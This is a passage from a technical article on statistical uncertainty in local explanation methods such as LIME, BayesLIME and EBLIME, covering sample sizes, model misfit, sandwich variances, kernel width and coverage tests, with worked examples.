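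Unlike W, the fraction t does not depend on the units of the black box's output, but t = 0.01 is strict. The table applies different precision requirements to the earlier example, assuming a gap of 0.5 between the largest and smallest importances.

| Requirement | Largest standard deviation allowed | Total perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval with half-width 0.05 | 0.0255 | 615 |
| 95% interval with full width 0.05 | 0.0128 | 2,459 |
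| Covert and Lee's rule with t = 0.01 | 0.005 | 16,000 |

Ranking features can take more or fewer perturbations, depending on how close their importances are. A test like S-LIME's, applied to the coefficients of the same surrogate, would separate two importances 0.1 apart after about 430 perturbations, but would need about 11,000 if they were 0.02 apart.

Covert and Lee also forecast how many samples will be needed, assuming that the variance falls in proportion to 1/n. Their early forecasts were too high on average but improved as samples accumulated. They had only experimental evidence that the variance of the original KernelSHAP falls at this rate, but *Shapley Values* (2025) has since confirmed it mathematically.

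The package *shapr* (2025) uses a version of this rule that takes the median over several explained inputs. It estimates the variances by bootstrapping, refitting the explanation to random resamples of the perturbations already queried. Goldwasser and Hooker report that bootstrapping is considerably more stable than Covert and Lee's variance estimate. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) notes that *shapr*'s documentation gives little detail about its bootstrap, and proposes two new versions.

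### Closeness to the best linear fit

All these rules concern the distance between the current explanation and the one the user would get from unlimited perturbations with the same kernel and sampling method. *What does LIME really see in images?* proves that, for any black box with bounded outputs, LIME's coefficients concentrate around such a limit as the number of perturbations grows. The sample size needed for this guarantee grows with the seventh power of the number of regions, which makes it far too large for planning. A similar bound in *GLIME* contains the factor 2⁴ᵈ, where d is the number of regions. For 20 regions this factor is about 10²⁴, although only about a million different perturbations exist.

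As perturbations are added, the surrogate approaches the best linear fit, which may still describe the black box poorly. In the example of the dog's eyes, perturbations-to-go would give a total of about 246 random perturbations for a half-width of 0.05, even though querying each of the four possible perturbations once gives the best linear fit exactly. The extra queries would narrow the credible intervals without reducing the surrogate's error of 0.2.

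## When the variance is small and the explanation is wrong

For a deterministic black box, the error term in BayesLIME's regression is all misfit, but BayesLIME models it as normally distributed noise with mean zero, independent across perturbations. The credible intervals therefore shrink as the sample grows, as they should for noise that averages out, even though the misfit does not.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (Ahn, Grana and colleagues, 2023) makes this criticism of BayesLIME directly. A local surrogate is usually misspecified, meaning that no linear model of the assumed form produced the data, but standard intervals assume that the surrogate is correct apart from mean-zero noise. As a result, an interval can be narrow around a number that doesn't answer the user's question and, separately, can understate the uncertainty in that number.

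### A narrow interval around one half

Suppose a classifier returns 1 for "bicycle" if both wheels are visible and 0 otherwise, so f(z) = z₁z₂. The user fits a surrogate with an intercept, weights all perturbations equally, and shows or hides each wheel with probability 1/2, so all four combinations are equally likely. The best linear fit is −0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂.

| Perturbation | Black box's answer | Surrogate's value | Error |
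|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 01 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Every error has a magnitude of 0.25, so s² approaches 0.25² = 0.0625. With 10,000 perturbations, each importance has a variance of 4 × 0.0625/10,000, or a standard deviation of 0.005. The 95 per cent credible interval is then 0.50 ± 0.01. With a million perturbations, it would be 0.500 ± 0.001.

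Yet hiding either wheel of the complete bicycle changes the output by 1, and then hiding the other changes nothing. The importance of 0.5 is the average of these two effects, and no single change to the picture has an effect of 0.5. Running the method again would not reveal the problem, because every large sample gives about 0.5.

Engineers who replace slow simulations with fast approximations face the same difficulty. *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (Swinburne and Perez, 2024) studies models fitted to quantum-chemistry calculations, which return nearly the same energy each time for the same arrangement of atoms. No single set of coefficients matches all the calculations, but ordinary Bayesian inference concentrates on one set as the data accumulate, and the stated uncertainty about the coefficients vanishes.

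### What the predictive variance keeps

The predictive variance does better on the bicycle. With an intercept, the leverage term is 3/N for every perturbation, so at N = 10,000 the predictive standard deviation is still 0.25, compared with a standard deviation of only 0.43 in the outputs themselves. Users can therefore tell from the predictive variance that the surrogate misses much of the black box's behaviour, which they would not learn from the credible intervals alone.

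The predictive variance still reflects some of this misfit because BayesLIME estimates σ² from the surrogate's errors. Swinburne and Perez instead fix the noise at the simulator's own level, which is close to zero, so in their setting both the coefficients and the predictions become overconfident. Their warning about underestimated prediction errors therefore applies more to BayesLIME's credible intervals than to its full predictive variance.

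But the predictive variance includes the misfit only as an average. Suppose a second classifier outputs 1 only when all three parts are visible, so f(z) = z₁z₂z₃. Under the same sampling, the best linear fit is −0.25 plus 0.25 for each visible part.

| Visible parts | Black box's answer | Surrogate's value | Error | Predictive standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
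| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The average squared error is again 0.0625, so the predictive variance is the same as for the bicycle. The variance is also the same for all eight perturbations, although the surrogate is exactly right for the three with one visible part and off by 0.5 for the original picture. The 95 per cent range for the original picture runs from 0.01 to 0.99, which just excludes the output of 1 that the user wanted to explain.

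Restoring the missing factor 1/π(z) would make the predictive variance differ between perturbations, but the pattern would depend on the kernel and not on the individual errors. Apart from the leverage term, the variance would always be smallest at the explained input, where the weight is highest. The individual errors are a better guide to where the fit is bad. The user already has them for every queried perturbation, and can also check the surrogate against the known output for the original picture without another query.

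### Proximity weights as precisions

The other fault is in the width of the credible intervals. *Weights in statistics* (2020) distinguishes several meanings of a weight in a regression. A precision weight of 10 means an observation has a tenth of the variance of one with weight 1. A frequency weight of 10 represents ten identical observations, and a sampling weight of 10 means one observation stands in for ten members of a population. In a linear regression, all of them give the same coefficients but different standard errors, so using the wrong kind of weight gives the wrong standard errors.

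BayesLIME treats proximity weights as precisions. In LIME they are closer to importance weights, the statistics program Stata's term for weights that imply nothing about the variance.

Suppose the surrogate's typical error is τ at every distance from the input. Suppose also that the sample is large enough for the prior not to matter and that the weights are unrelated to whether a given region is visible. Then

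s² = τ² · mean(π)

Vᵢᵢ ≈ 4 / (N · mean(π))

reported variance of an importance = s² · Vᵢᵢ ≈ 4τ²/N

The weights cancel, so the reported variance is the same as if all N perturbations counted equally. In fact each perturbation influences the estimate in proportion to its weight, and its contribution to the variance is proportional to the square of the weight:

actual variance ≈ 4τ² · mean(π²) / (N · mean(π)²)

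The reported variance is too small by a factor of about mean(π²)/[mean(π)]², where π is the weight of a perturbation. If 90 per cent of the weights are 0.01 and 10 per cent are 1, the mean weight is 0.109 and the mean squared weight is 0.1001, so the factor is 8.4 and the credible intervals are 2.9 times too narrow. Out of 1,000 perturbations, the 100 with weight 1 account for 100 of the total weight of 109. The explanation depends almost entirely on those 100 queries, but its intervals are as narrow as if it used all 1,000 equally.

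Survey statisticians call this factor Kish's design effect. They divide the number of respondents by it to get an effective sample size, as Zipf and Valliant (2025) explain in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*. In the example above, the effective sample size is 119. Zipf and Valliant also warn that the formula rests on very restrictive assumptions. For a survey of hospital spending that sampled larger hospitals more often, Kish's formula gave a design effect of 6.3. A formula that accounted for how spending rises with hospital size gave 0.7, so the unequal weights had made the estimate more precise.

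For local explanations, the doubtful assumption is that the surrogate's errors are equally large at all distances. Writing e for the error, the ratio of the actual to the reported variance is more generally

mean(π²e²) / [mean(π) · mean(πe²)]

The next table applies this to the same mixture of weights, with different errors for near perturbations (weight 1) and far ones (weight 0.01).

| Typical error, near | Typical error, far | Actual variance ÷ reported variance | Credible intervals |
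|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 2.9 times too narrow |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 times too narrow |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.0 | correct |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 1.7 times too wide |

When the weights of near and far samples differ by a factor of 100, the model assumes that the far errors are ten times as large as the near ones, and the intervals are correct if this holds. Some growth in the errors is plausible, because a surrogate often fits better close to the input. But the user chooses LIME's kernel, and there is no reason for the black box's departures from linearity to follow it.

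The size of the problem depends heavily on the kernel. With 20 regions and coin-flip sampling, the factor mean(π²)/mean(π)² is 1.04 at LIME's usual width for tabular data, 0.75√20, so the effect is negligible. At a width of 1.5 the factor is about 2.5, and the intervals should be roughly one and a half times as wide. With KernelSHAP's weights it is about 2,400, because 30 per cent of the total weight falls on the 0.004 per cent of copies with exactly one region greyed out or exactly one visible. This last figure applies only when the sample is very large, since smaller samples contain too few of those copies.

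Sampling perturbations in proportion to the kernel and weighting them equally in the fit avoids the problem. GLIME and the usual versions of KernelSHAP already sample this way, for other reasons.

### The sandwich variance

Statisticians have a standard repair for intervals that depend on a false assumption about the errors. The econometrician Halbert White popularised it in 1980, building on work from the 1960s. For a weighted regression the formula is

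sandwich variance = V₀ · (ZᵀWDWZ) · V₀, with V₀ = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹

Here D is a diagonal matrix containing the surrogate's squared error on each perturbation. The name comes from the formula's two identical outer matrices around a different one in the middle. If the squared errors are exactly σ²/π(z), as BayesLIME assumes, WDW equals σ²W and the formula reduces to σ²V₀, BayesLIME's covariance matrix without the prior. If the errors follow some other pattern, the middle matrix reflects it. A single squared error is a poor estimate of the variance at that perturbation, but the formula averages over all of them. Computing the formula requires no further queries.

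White's method is best known for handling noise that is larger in some places than in others. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, stress that it also works when there is no noise and the true function is not linear, as is the case for a local surrogate. They give the example of two random samples of five points each from the same curve. The fitted lines differ even though every point lies exactly on the curve, whereas two samples from a straight line would give the same fit. This randomness comes entirely from which inputs are sampled, so it is appropriate to measure it, but the usual formula does so by treating the curvature as interchangeable noise.

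Buja and colleagues compared the usual standard errors with sandwich estimates in a regression on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. The sandwich estimates ranged from 0.58 to 1.84 times the usual ones, depending on the coefficient. For the share of industrial property, using the sandwich estimate reduced the ratio of the coefficient to its standard error from a clearly significant 2.82 to an unconvincing 1.53. In theory, the two can differ by any factor in either direction.

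For a single coefficient in an equally weighted fit, the ratio of the correct variance to the usual one in large samples is

mean(e²x²) / [mean(e²) · mean(x²)]

where x is the part of the feature that the other features cannot predict. The ratio exceeds 1 if the errors tend to be large where x is far from zero. For image regions sampled by coin flips, with an intercept, x is always +½ or −½. Then x² is constant and the ratio is exactly 1 for any black box, however non-linear. In the bicycle example the sandwich interval is therefore also 0.50 ± 0.01. The sandwich corrects the width of an interval, but it leaves the interval centred on the best linear fit.

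Buja and colleagues note that the correction is less efficient than the usual formula when the model is correct, and that it is sensitive to outliers. It is also only approximate in small samples, where the residuals are too small because the surrogate was fitted to the same data. With 20 regions and 100 perturbations, the average leverage is about 0.2. One common adjustment divides each squared residual by 1 minus its leverage, which raises a typical squared residual by a quarter.

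#### Resampling the perturbations

Bootstrapping the perturbations, with each one kept paired with the model's output for it, gives standard errors similar to the sandwich estimator's. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) recommends this over holding the perturbations fixed and resampling only the errors, because the errors depend on the perturbations when the linear model is misspecified. In the Los Angeles data, the bootstrap and sandwich standard errors agreed to within 6 per cent.

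Ahn and colleagues use resampling for local explanations when the user has only a fixed set of past inputs and outputs. They take the points closest to the explained input, repeatedly fit a polynomial to a random subset of them, and report the range of the middle 95 per cent of the resulting importances. The width of this range depends strongly on the size of the subsets. If each subset contains 90 per cent of the points, the subsets overlap so much that the fits differ little. For a simple average, the spread would be only a third of the true sampling error, whereas subsets of half the points would give the right spread. Ahn and colleagues therefore do not claim a fixed confidence level for their intervals, and compare methods by how coverage rises with width.

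#### A posterior that does not collapse

Sandwich and bootstrap intervals still shrink to zero width as the sample grows, but Swinburne and Perez propose a distribution of coefficients that does not. For each data point, they find the coefficients that reproduce that point exactly while increasing the overall squared error as little as possible. The collection of these coefficient sets, or a box drawn around them, replaces the posterior. They show that for a nearly deterministic system, any distribution that rules out one of the observed outputs has a prediction error that grows without limit as the noise goes to zero. For linear models, their method only about doubles the computation needed for fitting.

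For the bicycle, both importances have to rise from 0.5 to 0.67 to reproduce the answer for 11. For 10, the first has to fall to 0.33 and the second has to rise to 0.67. The perturbation 01 gives the reverse, and 00 gives 0.33 for both. The importances therefore range from 0.33 to 0.67 however many queries the user makes. This range is far less misleading than 0.50 ± 0.01, but it still excludes 1, the effect of hiding one wheel of the complete bicycle. Swinburne and Perez designed the method to bound prediction errors, and a range of coefficients that does so may not contain the effect of a particular change to the input.

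### Two kernel widths, two confident answers

The posterior is also conditional on the kernel width w, which can change the explanation considerably. In the bicycle example, the best linear fit to z₁z₂ gives each wheel an importance of exactly p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/w²)), where p is the visibility probability equivalent to LIME's kernel. The intervals below are for 10,000 perturbations and ignore the prior, which has little effect at these widths.

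| Kernel width w | Importance of each wheel | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.50 | ± 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.56 | ± 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.73 | ± 0.009 |

At a width of 0.5, the importance would be 0.98, close to the effect of hiding one wheel. The intervals for widths 1 and 2 don't come close to overlapping, but each is about right for the best linear fit at its width.

Before LIME was published, Buja and colleagues had shown the general result that the coefficients of the best linear fit depend on where the inputs lie if and only if the true function is non-linear. Two studies of the same relationship can therefore get different coefficients even if both are done correctly. They also point out that a linear model looks better over a narrow range of inputs than over a wide one, which is the usual argument for a narrow kernel.

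Widening the neighbourhood can make an explanation worse while making it look more certain. Ahn and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to a sine wave. The line follows the wave closely over less than a quarter of a period, but flattens as the range grows. In their experiments, larger neighbourhoods also gave narrower intervals. A user could therefore be very confident that a feature has no effect at a point where the wave is rising steeply.

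Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured how the surrogate's error changes with the width on five tabular datasets. They compared LIME with LEMON, which also fits a linear surrogate but draws its samples directly from the kernel. For a naive Bayes classifier of wines with 13 features, increasing the width from 0.1 to 4 raised the root mean squared error from 0.009 to 0.848 for LIME and from 0.003 to 0.282 for LEMON. LIME's error at a width of 4 is larger than LEMON's and worse than predicting a probability of 0.5 everywhere, so most of it cannot be misfit that the best possible linear surrogate would share. LEMON's error is the better guide to that misfit, and it also grew with the width.

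Error did not always grow with kernel width. For a naive Bayes classifier of liver patients, LEMON's error was 0.026 at a width of 0.1, peaked at 0.295 at 0.3, and fell to 0.003 at 4. This is probably because the classifier returns nearly the same probability over most of a very wide neighbourhood, and a flat surface is easy to fit. A user who chose the width with the smallest residual scale would choose the widest kernel here and could get an explanation that gives hardly any feature much weight. Shrestha and colleagues add that LIME's default width for tabular data exceeds 1 whenever there are two or more features, and they do not consider it truly local.

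Bayesian fitting does not by itself make explanations less dependent on the kernel width. Zhao and colleagues found that BayLIME with a non-informative prior was about as sensitive to the width as LIME, even with sample sizes of around 1,000, chosen to keep random variation small. Informative priors made BayLIME less sensitive to the width but did not identify the right width.

Refitting the surrogate at several widths takes little computation if the user samples by coin flips, because only the weights change and the black box's outputs can be reused. Large differences between the fits would show that they depend on the width, which no single credible interval reflects.

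### Replies to the critique

Slack and colleagues concede in their conclusion that a framework built on local linear approximations may not accurately capture a black box that is highly non-linear around the input. They also expect BayesLIME and BayesSHAP to be vulnerable to attacks that Slack and other researchers had designed against LIME and SHAP. In those attacks, the owner of a biased classifier adds a component that detects perturbations and returns harmless predictions for them, while real inputs still get biased predictions. More queries would then narrow the intervals around a false explanation.

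They also tested whether the intervals respond to non-linearity. On two artificial surfaces, one linear and one made of sines and cosines, they ran LIME 1,000 times and BayesLIME once, with either 25 or 250 perturbations. LIME's explanations varied most on the non-linear surface with 25 perturbations, and BayesLIME's credible region was also widest there. This is an advantage, since one BayesLIME run gave a useful indication of how much LIME's explanations would vary over 1,000 runs.

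For the same number of perturbations, a surface that is harder to fit has a larger residual scale s², which widens the intervals. But the width also falls with the square root of the sample size, so going from 25 to 250 perturbations makes an interval about three times narrower even though the surface is just as non-linear. A narrow interval on its own therefore does not show that the black box is close to linear. Widths can help compare the difficulty of two explanations if the sample size, kernel and output scale are the same.

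#### The piecewise-linear test

Another experiment by Slack and colleagues compares the intervals with a known truth. They built a function of two variables that is linear in each quadrant of the plane, with different coefficients in each:

| Quadrant | Coefficient of x | Coefficient of y |
|---|---|---|
| x > 0, y > 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| x > 0, y ≤ 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| x ≤ 0, y > 0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

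The true explanation of a point was the pair of coefficients for its quadrant. BayesLIME's explanations tended to be closer to those coefficients when the widest credible interval was narrower, which is evidence that interval width can indicate more than sampling error.

The choice of function makes this result more likely, however, because the function is exactly linear within each quadrant. If all the perturbations stay in one quadrant, the misfit is zero and the best linear fit is also the true explanation. If some of them cross a border, the surrogate mixes the coefficients of two quadrants, so the misfit and the error in the explanation tend to increase together.

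At a border where the model's slope changes, a large sample makes the variance small even though the explanation is wrong. For a point at x = 0 with y far above zero, the coefficient of x is −0.8 on the left and 0.3 on the right. If the perturbations of x are drawn from a standard normal distribution and weighted equally, the best linear fit has a slope of −0.25, which is 0.55 away from both. With 10,000 perturbations and an intercept, the credible interval is −0.25 ± 0.007. The errors are largest for the perturbations farthest from the border, which also influence the slope most, so the correct variance is three times the usual one. The sandwich interval accounts for this but is only slightly wider, at −0.25 ± 0.011, and is still far from the slope on either side.

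#### The best linear fit as the target

A defender can also deny that 0.5 is the wrong answer for the bicycle. Slack and colleagues define the true feature importances as the coefficients of the best linear fit under the chosen kernel, and BayesLIME estimates those coefficients. According to *Assumption Lean Regression*, more data does not remove the gap between a model and reality, but in large samples that gap does not bias the estimate of the best approximation. On this view, the interval 0.50 ± 0.01 correctly describes a well-defined quantity.

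Slack and colleagues' proof of this convergence assumes more than it needs to. It treats the black box's answers as a linear function plus errors with mean zero, as though the linear model were true. Convergence to the best linear fit only requires the errors to be uncorrelated with the features, which Buja and colleagues point out is true by definition. The estimate therefore still converges, provided that the user keeps sampling from the same distribution. This argument doesn't justify the width of the interval, which still depends on how the errors relate to the weights.

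The statistician David Freedman objected to this kind of defence in 2006, asking why anyone should care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter". Buja and colleagues reply that the parameter is not wrong but needs a different interpretation. For any function, a regression coefficient is a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of observations, after adjusting for the other features. In the bicycle example, the coefficient means that showing one wheel raises the output by 0.5 on average over pictures, half of which show the other wheel.

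Ahn and colleagues instead define importance as the gradient at the input or, for a categorical feature, the change in output when the user switches only that feature to a reference value. Under this definition, each wheel has an importance of 1, which is far outside BayesLIME's interval. The disagreement is about what an explanation should report, so calculating variance can't settle it.

The defence is strongest for BayesSHAP. Shapley values divide the bicycle's output of 1 equally between the wheels, so 0.5 each is exactly what KernelSHAP is meant to estimate, and the linear model's misfit does not make it wrong. LIME's target has no such independent definition. It changes with the kernel width, so a LIME user who accepts the best linear fit as the truth also has to justify giving a wheel an importance of 0.56 rather than 0.73.

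## Checking whether the intervals cover the truth

A 95 per cent credible interval should contain the true feature importance about 95 per cent of the time. Coverage tests measure how often it does. Two such tests of BayesLIME gave contradictory results. Slack and colleagues (2021) found coverage close to 95 per cent. *EBLIME* (Zhong, Bhattacharya and Bukkapatnam, 2023) repeated the test with more perturbations and found coverage below 50 per cent on three of the same datasets.

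### Running a coverage test

A coverage test has five steps:

1. Decide what counts as the true importance.
2. Compute the true importances for each explained input as exactly as the budget allows.
3. Draw a fresh sample of N perturbations for each input, fit the surrogate and record the credible interval for every feature.
4. Count the share of intervals that contain the true value, and record their average width, since a wide enough interval covers anything.
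5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at several values of N and look for a trend.

The choice in step 1 determines which errors the test can find. If the truth is the method's own answer from a very large sample, the test checks only whether the intervals match the sampling error. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an even narrower test, which checks explanation bands against further random draws from the same method. A band meant to hold half of the distribution held 45.5 per cent of new draws, as expected for a band built from only 20 draws. The paper notes that such results do not compare the bands with a true distribution, but they do illustrate that a range estimated from few draws is slightly too narrow on average. A 95 per cent credible interval estimated from 100 posterior draws holds only about 93 per cent of the posterior, so it is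 better to test the exact Student-t interval.

Step 2 can be exact for small problems. The example in *Shapley Values* has only 14 combinations of features apart from the empty and full ones, so estimates from samples of growing size can be compared with the exact Shapley values. A photograph with 13 regions has 8,192 perturbations, and querying each once gives the best linear fit with no sampling error. With 20 regions there are over a million perturbations, and researchers usually estimate the truth from a sample of about 10,000.

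When the truth is estimated, the error in that estimate slightly lowers the measured coverage of good intervals. If the truth comes from a separate sample of 10,000, a perfectly calibrated 95 per cent interval would show coverage of 94.9 per cent at N = 100, 94.4 per cent at N = 500 and 92.6 per cent at N = 2,000. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026), which tests intervals for a different importance measure at four sample sizes, also approximates the truth from 10,000 observations. It reports both raw and adjusted coverage, and the adjustment raised coverage to the nominal level in almost all settings.

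The precision of the measured coverage rate also depends on the number of repetitions. With 100 independent intervals and a true coverage of 95 per cent, the measured rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Intervals for different features in one explanation are based on the same perturbations, so 100 explanations with 13 features each provide less information than 1,300 independent intervals.

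Step 5 helps distinguish an interval with the wrong width from one centred on the wrong value. The next table gives the coverage of a nominal 95 per cent interval in each case.

| Fault | N = 100 | N = 400 | N = 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Interval half as wide as it should be | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Centre off by half a posterior standard deviation at N = 100 | 92% | 83% | 48% |

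If the intervals are too narrow by a constant factor, coverage drops by the same amount at every sample size N. A fixed offset between the value the method converges to and the value taken as true has little effect on coverage when N is small. But the posterior standard deviation halves each time N quadruples, so the offset grows relative to the width of the interval. A test at N = 100 alone could easily miss the offset.

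Some studies use simpler checks. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* compares the standard deviation over 300 runs of KernelSHAP with the bootstrap estimates of it from those runs. With 16 features and 402 feature combinations, the bootstrap built into the *shapr* package underestimated the standard deviation for most features. This check can detect a wrong width but not a bias, because all the runs may centre on the same wrong value.

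*Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) counts how often 95 per cent credible intervals for local Shapley values exclude zero. This count measures coverage directly when a feature's true value is zero, because any interval that excludes zero then misses the true value. An interval for any other feature can exclude zero and still miss the true value.

### The 2021 test

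Slack and colleagues took the best linear fit as the truth and computed it from 10,000 perturbations. They then checked 95 per cent credible intervals from 100 perturbations. Coverage ranged from 91.4 to 97.2 per cent for BayesLIME, depending on the dataset, and from 87.9 to 98.4 per cent for BayesSHAP. The lowest figure, 87.9, is for BayesSHAP on COMPAS. (The paper's text gives 89.2 as the bottom of the range, which doesn't match its own table.)

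These are good results for samples of 100, and they suggest that treating misfit as Gaussian noise does not make the intervals much worse at that size. But the test used only one sample size, so it could not show whether coverage changes with sample size.

Slack and colleagues also varied n₀ and σ₀², the size and mean squared error of the imaginary earlier sample that the prior on σ² represents. They measured the coverage of BayesLIME's intervals on MNIST images of the digit 4, in per cent:

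| | σ₀² = 10⁻⁵ | σ₀² = 0.1 | σ₀² = 1 | σ₀² = 10 | σ₀² = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n₀ = 10⁻⁵ | 95.7 | 95.7 | 96.4 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| n₀ = 0.1 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 96.9 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| n₀ = 1 | 96.5 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| n₀ = 10 | 94.2 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| n₀ = 100 | 72.2 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

They conclude that calibration is not very sensitive to the prior. That holds for weak priors like BayesLIME's default, but nine of the 25 combinations in the table have coverage of 100 per cent, which means their intervals are too wide to be 95 per cent intervals.

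The pattern follows from the posterior scale of σ², which is (n₀σ₀² + Ns²)/(n₀ + N). When n₀ is small compared with N, the prior affects this scale almost entirely through the product n₀σ₀², which is added to the total squared error. The three combinations with a product of 1 have similar coverage, between 98.2 and 98.9 per cent. In the bottom left corner, 100 imaginary observations with almost no error halve the scale, which narrows the intervals by a factor of about 1.4.

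### EBLIME's critique and re-test

Zhong and colleagues object that BayesLIME uses a single scale, σ², for both the surrogate's errors and the prior on the importances. They argue that the two can differ. If two regions happen to be hidden together in most perturbations, for example, their separate importances are uncertain even when the surrogate fits well. Their method, EBLIME, gives the importances a scale of their own through a random ridge parameter λ:

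φ | σ², λ ~ Normal(0, σ²I/λ)

1/√λ ~ half-Cauchy(0, 1)

σ² ~ inverse-gamma(1, 1)

The half-Cauchy is a distribution over positive numbers with a very heavy tail, so the prior allows both very small and very large importances. BayesLIME corresponds to fixing λ at 1. A larger λ shrinks the importances more strongly towards zero.

The posterior of λ has no standard form, but its density is easy to compute up to a constant:

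p(λ | Y) ∝ |M|^(−1/2) · Q^(−(1 + N/2)) · p(λ)

where M = W⁻¹ + ZZᵀ/λ and Q = YᵀM⁻¹Y + 2. At λ = 1, Q is BayesLIME's total squared error, Ns², plus 2 from the prior on σ². In their experiments, Zhong and colleagues evaluated this density at 20,000 values of λ between 0 and 1. They then drew a value of λ, a value of σ² given λ, and importances given both, and repeated this 2,500 times to approximate the posterior.

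The critique is right that λ = 1 is arbitrary, and the choice can matter a great deal when there are few perturbations. But its conclusion about the shared scale is too strong, because the importances and the errors have the same scale only in the prior. The posterior covariance matrix is σ²V, and V already has large entries for regions that the perturbations rarely separate.

Zhong and colleagues also credit λ with regularising the fit when regions are correlated, but BayesLIME already does this with λ = 1. EBLIME's λ never exceeded 1 in the experiments, so EBLIME never regularised more strongly than BayesLIME.

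For the re-test, they took the truth from LIME with 10,000 perturbations and checked 95 per cent intervals at three sample sizes on the 15 datasets and image classes from the 2021 study. These are seven of the results, in per cent:

| Dataset | EBLIME, N = 100 | N = 200 | N = 400 | BayesLIME, N = 100 | N = 200 | N = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French bulldog | 98.9 | 98.1 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 69.7 | 43.5 |
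| Scuba diver | 99.4 | 97.2 | 95.6 | 87.5 | 73.2 | 61.2 |
| Digit 1 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 96.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 64.2 |
| Digit 4 | 99.0 | 97.6 | 96.2 | 93.2 | 92.3 | 87.9 |
| Digit 9 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 92.9 | 92.8 |
| COMPAS | 96.9 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 45.7 | 22.7 | 9.8 |
| German Credit | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.1 | 90.5 | 90.6 | 91.5 |

BayesLIME's coverage fell as N grew on most datasets, but stayed near 91 per cent on German Credit. In a finer test on 100 bulldog photographs, repeated with five random seeds, BayesLIME's coverage fell from about 93 per cent at N = 50 to about 35 per cent at N = 500. EBLIME's coverage stayed above 95 per cent everywhere.

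Zhong and colleagues do not report how wide EBLIME's intervals were, so it's unclear how much precision was lost to get this coverage. They compare the two methods' variances on maps of the photographs and conclude that BayesLIME's estimates were less certain for the dogs' faces. But they first rescaled each method's variances to a common range, so the maps show only which regions had higher or lower variance within each method.

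A practical test compared how well the methods located defects in ultrasound images of 3D-printed parts. EBLIME located the defect in 50 of 69 images, and LIME and BayesLIME each located it in 48. A difference of two images is too small to show that EBLIME is better.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree even at N = 100. On COMPAS, Slack and colleagues measured coverage of at least 91.4 per cent for BayesLIME, while Zhong and colleagues measured 45.7 per cent, so their set-ups must differ. One known difference is the number of image regions, about 20 in the 2021 study and about 13 in the 2023 study, but this can't explain the gap on COMPAS because that dataset is tabular.

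#### A fixed offset

The falling coverage looks like the effect of a fixed offset. This is an inference from the published figures, which neither group tested. Suppose that on the bulldog photographs BayesLIME converges to a value that differs from the reference by one posterior standard deviation at N = 100:

| N | Offset in posterior standard deviations | Predicted coverage | Measured coverage |
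|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.71 | 89% | about 93% |
| 100 | 1 | 83% | 84.1% |
| 200 | 1.41 | 71% | 69.7% |
| 400 | 2 | 48% | 43.5% |
| 500 | 2.24 | 39% | about 35% |

The match is close for a calculation with one adjustable number. It is worse for COMPAS, where an offset of about two standard deviations at N = 100 predicts coverage of 46, 17 and 1.5 per cent at the three sample sizes. The measured coverage fell more slowly, perhaps because some features have large offsets and others almost none. German Credit shows no sign of an offset. Its steady coverage of 91 per cent is consistent with intervals that are centred correctly but about 14 per cent too narrow.

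Zhong and colleagues also suspect that BayesLIME's posterior mean deviates from the truth and that its intervals then narrow around the wrong value. They do not establish why the mean deviates.

The fixed λ is an unlikely cause, because the prior's influence fades faster than the intervals narrow as N grows. With an importance of 0.3, a residual scale of 0.01 and an average proximity weight of 0.5, the prior pulls the estimate towards zero by about 0.8 posterior standard deviations at N = 100 but only 0.4 at N = 400. If this pull were the cause, coverage would rise with N instead of falling.

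Misfit is a more plausible cause of the offset, though it can't produce one alone. If the reference and the intervals use the same kernel, sampling rule and form of surrogate, both converge to the same best linear fit, even if that fit is poor. But when the black box is non-linear, any difference in these settings changes the best fit. In the bicycle example, changing the kernel width from 2 to 1 raised each wheel's importance from 0.56 to 0.73. Focused sampling can also change the best fit by altering the mix of perturbations.

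The two programs may also fit different surrogates. LIME's surrogate has an intercept, but the published BayesLIME model does not. For the bicycle with equal weights, the best linear fit gives each wheel 0.5 with an intercept and 0.33 without one. For d regions, each visible half the time, leaving out an intercept of c adds 2c/(d + 1) to every importance, so the effect shrinks as the number of regions grows. With 13 regions, equal weights and a typical error of 0.1, an intercept of 0.15 would still shift each importance by about one posterior standard deviation at N = 100.

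*Smooth Sailing* (2025) reports the same kind of failure in spatial statistics, where researchers fit a linear model to data from one set of places and use it to describe another. When the target places differed from those in the data, both the ordinary and the sandwich intervals were extremely narrow and had zero coverage.

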